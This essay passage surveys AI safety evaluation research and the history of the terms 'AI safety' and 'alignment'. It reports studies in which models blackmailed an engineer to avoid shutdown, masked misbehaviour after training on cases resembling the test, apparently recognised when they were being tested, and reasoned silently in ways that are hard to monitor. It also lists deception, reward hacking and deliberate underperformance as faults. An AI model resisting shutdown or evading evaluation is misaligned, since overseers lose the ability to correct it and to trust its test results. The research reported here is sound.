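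*Safety by Measurement*, a May 2025 review of safety evaluation by Markov Grey and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, distinguishes tests of what a model can do when pushed, tests of what it tends to do by default, and tests of whether safeguards hold against a model that is trying to get round them. It lists the incentive to safety-wash among the field's difficulties, alongside proving that a model lacks an ability and the possibility that a model will underperform on purpose. Ren and colleagues noticed a similar division in their results. Scores on ETHICS, which tests whether a model knows what is right, rose with capability, while scores on MACHIAVELLI, which tests what a model does, did not. The distinction is a sensible first guess, but they warned against relying on it without measuring.

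### Improving safety without improving capability

Comparing a model with itself now takes so little compute that it can be done thousands of times. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods to correct ten faults, including deception, social bias, reward hacking and complying with jailbreaks. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel on a small model, trained it for about half an hour at a time, and tried to raise its scores on three to five benchmarks at once.

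They scored each method on each benchmark by the share of the possible improvement it achieved. If the untrained model scores 60% and the trained one scores 80%, the method has closed half the gap to 100% and gets 0.5. They combined these scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies the numbers together before taking a root. A method that scores 0.9 on two benchmarks and 0 on a third therefore gets 0 overall, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.6. They also excluded any method that significantly lowered the model's results on tests of general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

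For all ten faults, the top method did better than the original model on a further benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times the size of the original, and nearly always reduced bad behaviour when another AI tried to provoke it in long conversations. Each comparison was between a model and the same model after half an hour of extra training, so greater general ability can explain little of the improvement, and the strongest version of the charge, that safety scores go up only because models get smarter, is false for these faults.

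When the agents tried to improve their results on only one benchmark, the gains did not carry over to others. This is a reason not to judge a field by its progress on a single benchmark. Chen and colleagues also chose faults that researchers already knew how to score. They contrast these with scalable oversight and uncovering a model's hidden knowledge, which have no reliable score to improve. Those two problems are closer to the ones that worried MIRI.

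### Training on cases like the test

A safety score can also rise without the model becoming safer or more capable if developers train it on examples that resemble the test. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to fix this in its own models.

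The researchers first used Claude to generate tens of thousands of dilemmas similar to those in the test, in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI behaved well. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on these reduced its rate of misbehaviour on the test only from 22% to 15%. They then produced new transcripts in which the AI also explained its values while declining to misbehave. Training on these reduced the rate to about 3%, and roughly three times as much of this data reduced it to about 1%.

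By that test alone, they had almost solved the problem. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which put the model in many other situations. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer. Anthropic had used it on a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. In situations unlike its training, it still misbehaved far more often than its successor, Claude Opus 4.5.

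Sonnet 4.5's good scores may have had another cause. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the model had become much better at realising when it was being tested. Anthropic's tests had shown it misbehaving 0% of the time, which Nanda said made it seem that the company had "magically solved alignment". Both explanations could be true, since training on thousands of artificial dilemmas may well teach a model what an artificial dilemma looks like.

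MIRI had raised the same difficulty in 2016 with its lunch machine, because more training of the same sort could not show which goal the machine had learned. A model that declines to blackmail an engineer in 10,000 stories may likewise have good values, or it may only have learned what to do in that kind of story.

Kutasov and colleagues then found training that carried over better. They wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives careful advice. These look quite unlike the test, where the AI itself faces the dilemma and has to act, but they reduced misbehaviour on it as much as the artificial dilemmas did, with 3 million tokens of text (a token is a short word or part of one) instead of 85 million. The resulting model also did best in the broader audits. The quality of the advice was crucial. When they left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer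 to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why), the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably, most of which had nothing to do with blackmail. A large, well-made set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. They suspected that a model without enough relevant safety training falls back on what it learned from the internet about AIs, including science fiction in which AIs behave badly.

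This work supports Amodei's claim in 2016 that experiments provide feedback. The researchers thought their safety training might have accidentally rewarded the blackmail, other training might have caused it, or the safety training might have left a gap. They tested these explanations and concluded that the gap was mostly to blame, since almost none of the safety training had involved a model using software tools. But they learned which remedy worked only because they had kept some tests separate from the training, and they would have stopped too early if they had relied on the original test.

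### Whether the improvements last

A later stage of training can undo what an earlier one achieved. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of the constitution documents survived further training by reinforcement learning. However, the tasks in that training were meant to make the model harmless, so this was a fairly gentle test. Companies also use reinforcement learning to make models better at difficult problems, with rewards that may have nothing to do with good behaviour.

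OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging result. The company trained a model on documents about misaligned AI, which made it behave worse in situations close to those in the documents. The effect tended to disappear after the model was trained in reasoning. In more realistic tests, where models chatted with users or carried out tasks, those trained on documents about well-behaved AIs scored much like those trained on documents about badly behaved ones. OpenAI describes these as early negative results and hopes that other versions of the method will work better. The two companies' results do not contradict each other, since they used different models, documents and later training, but anyone who reads only Anthropic's would be too optimistic about the method.

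Researchers at Anthropic also differ in emphasis on how well alignment training generalizes. Kutasov and colleagues reported in May 2026 that good alignment training can carry over to quite different situations. In December, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both can be true, since Kutasov and colleagues had to try many datasets before finding ones that worked. Lindsey's remark is the better guide to what happens when developers train a model in an ordinary way and check it less thoroughly.

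Neither view implies that progress since 2016 was illusory. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, who also worked on the research by Kutasov and colleagues, called most current models "pretty well aligned". He found it a close call between the considered wishes of Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, and those of an average person. He was still very worried about future models. Kutasov and colleagues similarly say that the failures they studied could not yet cause a catastrophe and that their methods might not work on much more capable systems. Defenders of near-term work can fairly say that models now behave better than their predecessors, and critics can fairly answer that nobody has yet run the experiment they consider most important.

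That experiment may also become harder to run. Researchers learn much of what they know about a model's motives by reading the reasoning it writes before acting. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. A model that reasons silently could get a perfect safety score for bad reasons without leaving a written trace of them. Lindsey's team has therefore shifted much of its effort from its long-term goal of fully understanding neural networks to detecting misbehaviour from a model's internal activity.

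## Who had a claim to the word "safety", and whether renaming helped

The charge of dilution also depends on the assumption that the term "AI safety" belonged to the existential-risk community. Engineers had worked on safety for decades and used the word in a stricter sense. Researchers who studied AI's present harms thought superintelligence was the distraction. Some later writers argue instead that people worried about extinction narrowed a broad field.

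### What engineers mean by safety

In November 2018 a member of a mailing list for system safety engineers recommended an AI safety researcher's website. Peter Ladkin, a safety specialist, replied in *AI and safety* (2018) that the term might have nothing to do with "safety as we conceive it". He quoted a list of topics that ran from poisoned training data and biased models, through unwanted side effects, to superintelligence. The list did not connect these topics with harm to people or the environment or with damage to things, which is what engineers normally mean by a lack of safety. Ladkin wondered whether the researchers were talking about reliability. Engineers had been pointing out the confusion between safety and reliability for thirty years.

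Ladkin distinguishes reliability from safety. A lift that keeps breaking down with its doors open on the ground floor is unreliable but safe, while Bostrom's paperclip machine is perfectly reliable and kills everyone. The distinction is therefore a bigger problem for some near-term research than for people worried about extinction. An image classifier's error rate is only a matter of reliability until someone explains who gets hurt when it is wrong, but the harm of extinction needs no explanation.

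Those who feared superintelligence had themselves borrowed the word "safety" from engineers, as Yampolskiy did in proposing "AI safety engineering". Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, start from the engineers' definition, under which a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Risk combines the likelihood and severity of harm, and what counts as acceptable differs between industries.

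Fearnley and Habli apply the psychologist Nick Haslam's observation that the meanings of words for harm tend to expand. In the 1970s "bullying" meant intentional, repeated aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one. It crept downwards to cover milder acts, such as unintentional or unrepeated ones, and outwards to cover new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague. They argue that "safety" in AI has crept in both directions too. It moved downwards when researchers who had once counted only injury, death and severe psychological damage began to count low mood and dependence on chatbots. It moved outwards to include systemic injustice, such as biased hiring, and existential risk. In their account, both sides of the dispute extended a word that others were already using.

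The argument is more convincing for injustice than for extinction. Death is a core harm in the engineers' own definition, so a machine that killed everyone would do a kind of harm the definition already covers, on a much larger scale. Fearnley and Habli answer that existential risk also includes the loss of human autonomy and of the ability to create a worthwhile future. Those harms are new, but they are not the part of existential risk that most people find alarming.

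They attribute the creep to changes in AI. Systems that hold conversations, adapt and reach millions of people can do things that a nuclear power station's control system never could. This explains fairly well why governments added manipulation and mental health to their lists in 2023, but it doesn't explain the widening of 2015 and 2016, when the people responsible were writing research agendas about cleaning robots and cars.

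Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the creep is good or bad overall. One benefit they see is that once "safety" can mean many things, developers who write a safety case have to state which harms they have dealt with and for whom. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, an idea the British nuclear industry developed more than sixty years ago. The drawback is that the field becomes more quarrelsome and its subject unclear. After the 2023 Bletchley summit, the philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun".

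### Superintelligence as the distraction

In June 2016, the month *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared, Kate Crawford made the opposite of the dilution complaint. In *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, published in the New York Times, she called the fear of superintelligence a distraction from present discrimination and complained that warnings about it had attracted millions of dollars and many conferences. That was partly unfair, because the research agenda that Elon Musk's gift supported also covered present problems.

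That October Crawford and Calo (2016) set out the argument at more length in *Nature*. They wrote that hospitals, courts and police forces were already using AI, but that there were no agreed methods for assessing its lasting effects on people. Public debate, they said, focused instead on thought experiments about robot rulers and self-driving cars choosing whom to kill. They proposed "social-systems analysis", which would examine a system's effects on everyone it touches, from design to regulation, and draw on law, sociology and anthropology as well as computer science.

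One of their examples is a program that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It worked well in most cases but recommended sending patients with asthma home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had always sent such patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records of people who had needed further care. A programmer who looked only at the data would have had trouble finding the mistake, because a hospital rule had caused it.

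That error could have killed a patient, so it is a safety problem on the strictest engineering definition. Crawford and Calo wanted researchers and funders to pay attention to systems in use, and were not trying to claim the name "AI safety". They and the people who feared dilution each believed that the other side's topic was taking attention from the real danger, but neither side had measured whether it was.

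### Whether the field was diluted or narrowed

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, argue that recent discussion has narrowed AI safety to existential risk and overshadowed decades of engineering work on reliable systems. They think this narrowing shuts out researchers with other motives, leads the public to think the field is only about doomsday, and makes people who doubt the doomsday predictions resist safety measures in general.

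They support this with a review of the research literature. On 1 November 2023 they searched two large databases for papers whose title, abstract or keywords combined a term for AI or machine learning with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They narrowed the search with terms for the stages of a system's life, from design to removal, and found 2,666 papers. Following citations from 11 influential papers gave them another 117. They discarded papers that were not mainly about AI, that did not give the need for safe AI as a motive, or that applied only to one narrow use. That left 383, which they sorted by the risk each addressed:

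| Risk | Number of papers | Typical subject |
|---|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | 110 | Classifying correctly despite mislabelled or corrupted data |
| Lack of monitoring | 72 | Working out how an opaque system reaches its answers |
| System misspecification | 66 | Getting the requirements or the design wrong |
| Lack of control enforcement | 57 | Systems whose goals do not match people's preferences |
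| Unsafe exploration | 54 | Learning by trial and error without causing damage |
| Adversarial attack | 49 | Inputs designed to cause errors |
| Non-stationary distribution | 47 | Conditions that change after training |
| Undesirable behaviour | 20 | Machines that rewrite themselves or resist correction |

The numbers add up to 475 because some papers address more than one risk. The two categories closest to MIRI's concerns, control enforcement and undesirable behaviour, make up about a sixth of that total. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of ordinary engineering safety and that the field's breadth is a reason not to equate it with existential risk.

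The review shows that there is a lot of varied work, but it is poor evidence of who had a claim to the word "safety". Its search for "robust" assumed that robustness belonged to the field. The largest category consists mostly of work on accuracy with bad data, which Ladkin would presumably call reliability. The review acknowledges that it also left out most papers that had not passed peer review and the online forums where many people worried about extinction publish.

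The dates also weaken the claim that the field narrowed. Counted by risk, the review has 32 entries for 2015 to 2017 and 409 for 2018 to 2023. The growth of machine learning accounts for much of the increase. Still, most of the breadth in the review dates from after the name had spread, so it cannot show that "AI safety" was a broad field before the existential-risk community arrived.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, rely less on history. They concede that the catastrophic meaning is as old as the phrase, but argue that the best definition would count a project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Research on bias, privacy and misinformation would then belong as fully as research on superintelligence. Work on whether an AI's power over people is legitimate, or on how AI might improve democracy, would often fall outside because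 its purpose is not to reduce harm.

They give two main reasons. First, the broad definition explains what the field's typical projects have in common. Most technical work in AI safety consists of experiments on present systems and has no special link to extinction. A language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, which is that its training text contained such material, so it would be odd to put the two problems in different fields. Second, the narrow definition leads to bad decisions. If two teams ran the same experiments, only the one that added a paragraph about future superintelligence would count as doing safety research. Researchers who already believe in the catastrophe would write that paragraph, and others would lose funding and influence.

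Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that work on catastrophe would lose only its automatic priority. Funders would judge every project by how much harm it is likely to prevent. Work on catastrophe would still come first if it prevents the most harm, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that it won't.

This reply assumes that funders can judge how much harm a project will prevent. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves point out that research on existing systems is much easier to assess. Funders who compare all the projects under one heading are therefore likely to favour results they can check, as people who complained of dilution feared. The reply also treats labels inconsistently, because the narrow name does much damage only if funders follow labels rather than merit, and in that case the broad name can mislead them too.

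The broad definition also had somewhat less early support than Harding and Kirk-Giannini suggest. They cite *Concrete Problems* as an influential example of it, but in that paper Amodei and colleagues treated fairness as a separate class of problem.

### Yudkowsky's answer

Reed Albergotti, a technology editor, asked Yudkowsky about the broader use of "safety" for *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* (2024), an article on the news site Semafor. Yudkowsky said that people need different names for stopping AI from killing everyone and for making banks' AI lend fairly. He said that broadening definitions is "usually foolish" because it is wiser to think about different problems differently.

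This is a sensible argument, and it doesn't depend on who used the word first. It applies equally to people worried about bias, who gain nothing from a word that also covers bioweapons. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, similarly advised people worried about deepfakes to talk about deepfakes. The institute's conference and grants in 2015 had done much to put such different worries under one name.

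Yudkowsky also offered what he called a guess at the explanation. He said most people who work on AI bias had been scornful of extinction risk, and he thought they were trying to broaden every word for efforts against extinction in order to end those efforts. He gave no evidence, and according to Krueger, the people worried about extinction did the broadening themselves.

Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti that the name had always been broad. Nelson said that academics and companies' trust and safety teams had done the first work on safe algorithms, and that the British government tried to narrow the subject when it set up its AI Safety Institute in late 2023. People were indeed studying harmful software long before 2015, but MIRI and Yampolskiy were early users of the phrase "AI safety", and they used it for the dangers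 of superintelligence.

Using a name early does not give a group ownership of it, especially after the group has invited others to share it. Still, the existential-risk community did not lose the word "safety" altogether. Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite a 2024 study by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, which found that AI safety practitioners were generally interested in preventing long-term catastrophes.

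### "Alignment" and its several meanings

"Alignment" was the first replacement to spread widely. In *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety?*, a participant in the rationalist community, the online circle around Yudkowsky and LessWrong, explained that "AI safety" had come to mean ethical and security concerns. The writer had seen only people from that community call "alignment" the preferred term.

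Yudkowsky gave a further reason around 2015. Nobody has a theory of "bridge safety" separate from the theory of building bridges that stay up, and he thought "AI safety" wrongly suggested that engineers could first build an advanced AI and then make it safe. He defined AI alignment as the study of how to develop sufficiently advanced machine intelligence so that running it "produces good outcomes in the real world".

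In April 2018 Paul Christiano published a much narrower definition, under which an AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. Suppose an AI believes that its operator likes apples and buys some, but the operator prefers oranges. The AI is still aligned in Christiano's sense, because it was trying to do what the operator wanted and was only wrong about what that was. Teaching it more about the operator would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one. Christiano wanted to separate alignment from other problems, such as working out what people really value, which he thought were less urgent and would probably need different methods.

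Wei Dai, a long-standing participant in these debates, objected that MIRI had used "alignment" more broadly first, so when he or Christiano called alignment the most urgent problem, listeners might assume the wrong sense. Dai also thought the narrow definition made some urgent problems look unimportant. An AI might sincerely try to help people and still corrupt their values, for example by giving them power faster than their moral judgement could develop or by producing wrong but extremely persuasive philosophical arguments. Christiano's definition classed these as failures of competence, not alignment.

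Christiano and Dai went back through old documents to establish what people had meant by "aligned". Christiano pointed out that MIRI had first used it for a system that reliably pursues beneficial goals, which is close to the narrow sense. A MIRI employee had also recommended the word to him as a replacement for "AI control". Dai cited Yudkowsky's definition and an earlier one by Christiano, who had described the subject in *AI alignment topics* as building AI systems which "robustly advance human interests".

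Christiano eventually accepted that Yudkowsky's definition was the older one but called it extremely bad, because it would include work on AI ethics if that work improves outcomes, and even work on making AI more capable. Christiano said that people who defined the word so loosely could not complain when its meaning drifted, but agreed that nobody should use a definition to quietly settle which research matters most.

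This repeated the quarrel over "AI safety" on a smaller scale, among people who all took extinction seriously. Listeners learned too little from a broad definition, but a narrow one seemed to exclude problems that some people considered vital. Christiano compromised by using a longer name, "intent alignment", but in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP still said "alignment" first and then gave the more specific term.

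The longer name kept its meaning, but people still disagreed about what the shorter one meant. *Alignment as Aimability or as Goalcraft?* complained that they could not agree whether alignment meant making AI do what its owner intends or making AI good. The difference matters a great deal if the owner is a tyrant. According to one later account from MIRI's side, the institute wanted a neutral replacement for "Friendly AI" and coordinated with Stuart Russell on "alignment", but failed to make sure that they meant the same thing by it.

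There was also a case for keeping the old name. *Branding*, a post whose writer preferred "AGI safety", observed that engineers, politicians and military leaders understand and like "safety", while "alignment" means nothing to people hearing it for the first time. "Safety" also covers methods that do not involve an AI's goals, such as confining it.

### How chatbots changed "alignment"

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, only continued the text it was given. A user who wanted the French for "apple" could type a list of other fruits with their translations and let the model fill in the next line. According to Krueger's *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, alignment techniques turned the model into a product that anyone could use by giving it instructions, and alignment, which most researchers had dismissed as nonsense, became central to AI almost overnight.

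The meaning of "alignment" also changed as researchers began to use it for getting language models to do what people want, which requires competence as well as the right intent. A model that mistranslates a word because its French is poor is misaligned in this sense, but not in Christiano's, which concerns only what the model is trying to do. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* argued in 2023 that alignment research was in practice solving the problem of building "a product that people will pay for". Nate Soares had already written, in *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?*, that the word was "slowly sliding backwards on the semantic treadmill" and that he might soon need another.

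Krueger's *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* gives a good example of how far the meaning of "alignment" shifted. Krueger's 2021 doctoral thesis said that "AI alignment" was more specific to existential risk than "AI safety". About five years later, a researcher told Krueger, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff".

The change brought many more people to the problem of controlling what AI systems try to do, which is a gain if any of their methods carry over. It also made it easier to give a false impression of progress. Krueger worries most about what he calls the assurance problem, which is how to tell whether an AI is trustworthy. When a company says that its model is aligned, it means that its staff think so, but listeners may think that somebody has checked the model's goals.

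In December 2022, soon after the release of ChatGPT, Christiano raised a different danger in *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications*. Companies were using alignment techniques to make their chatbots extremely cautious and inoffensive. People annoyed by the chatbots might conclude that this was all alignment meant and oppose the research that Christiano considered necessary to prevent a catastrophe. Christiano put the total risk of an irreversible catastrophe, such as extinction, at around 10–20%. On this view, alignment lets a developer control whether a system will discuss politics or write sexual material. Whether it should do so is a separate question for developers, customers and legislators.

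The comments gave some support to the worry. One reader thought alignment had turned into "forcing AI to express the correct politics" so quickly that nobody noticed. Christiano answered that honesty and helpfulness had each mattered more than politics even in the work on ChatGPT. Another reader said many users were angry when Stability AI removed sexual images from the training data of its image generator, Stable Diffusion 2.0, and knew of one person who had bought an expensive computer to train an uncensored version. But those users were objecting to a worse product, and they would probably have been just as angry if nobody had ever used the word "alignment".

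Christiano's post recommends testing alignment methods on present systems, but its title also led some readers to think he was saying that alignment had nothing to do with such systems. Stephen Casper, another safety researcher, agreed about the backlash but wrote a reply disputing the idea that existential safety work and near-term work are separate.

### "Existential safety" and "notkilleveryoneism"

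In 2020 Andrew Critch and Krueger published a research agenda on "human existential safety". According to *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020), a blog post that welcomed their vocabulary, Critch distinguished existential safety from safety in general, and "delegation" to AI systems from "alignment". The first distinction directly addresses dilution because the name identifies the risk. Work on preventing car crashes might contribute to existential safety, but someone would have to explain how.

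"Existential safety" has kept its meaning better than "alignment" has, but a commenter in the existential-risk community pointed out that listeners easily shorten it to "AI safety", which to many of them meant self-driving cars. Krueger now finds that "AI safety" once again serves as shorthand for existential safety, while also covering a larger set of concerns.

Others, including Yudkowsky, used the joking name "AI notkilleveryoneism", which makes their goal plain and is hard to misunderstand. One person suggested giving the Alignment Forum a similar name to make its subject clear. The word resists dilution because no company would use it to advertise a chatbot's politeness. But few ministers or universities would adopt a name that isn't respectable, and the wish for respectability had helped to widen the meaning of "AI safety" in the first place.

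### From safety to security

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The American institute dropped "safety" from its name a few months later. Krueger attributes some of this rebranding to people confusing safety with "wokeness". He writes that the Trump administration and parts of the technology industry used that confusion to dismiss widely held worries about unemployment, autonomous weapons and extinction. Developers had made this easier by focusing much of their early language-model safety work on racial and gender bias.

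Albergotti had reported the same fear a year earlier. Someone who attended a meeting of the White House's AI advisory committee worried that the broad definition mixed political subjects, such as content moderation, with uncontroversial ones, such as preventing bioweapons, so that conservatives would reject all of it as "woke AI". This is the most plausible harm attributed to the wide meaning. The critics of 2016–2019 had feared that people would be reassured, whereas here people who disliked one part of the package became suspicious of the rest. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh predict the same reaction to the narrow meaning, from people who think the talk of extinction is absurd.

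By dropping bias, the British institute separated the subjects much as Yudkowsky had recommended. The new name fits the alignment problem imperfectly, because "security" normally means protection against criminals, spies and hostile states, and a misaligned AI need not be working for any of them. But the institute continued to support alignment research, launching a fund of about £15 million for it in July 2025.

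It is much harder to show that the original loss of the name did damage. Evidence might be a funder who turned down work on superintelligence because they believed robustness researchers had it covered, or a survey in which officials mistook progress on image classifiers for progress against extinction. The three 2025 papers on the meaning of safety contain no such evidence, since none measures the harm done by a broad or a narrow name. Krueger, who has complained about the dilution more openly than most, doubts that the attempt to discredit safety as "woke" has worked very well, and thinks confusing uses of the term have not damaged the discussion too badly. He considers "alignment", the word that was supposed to solve the problem, more dangerous than "safety".
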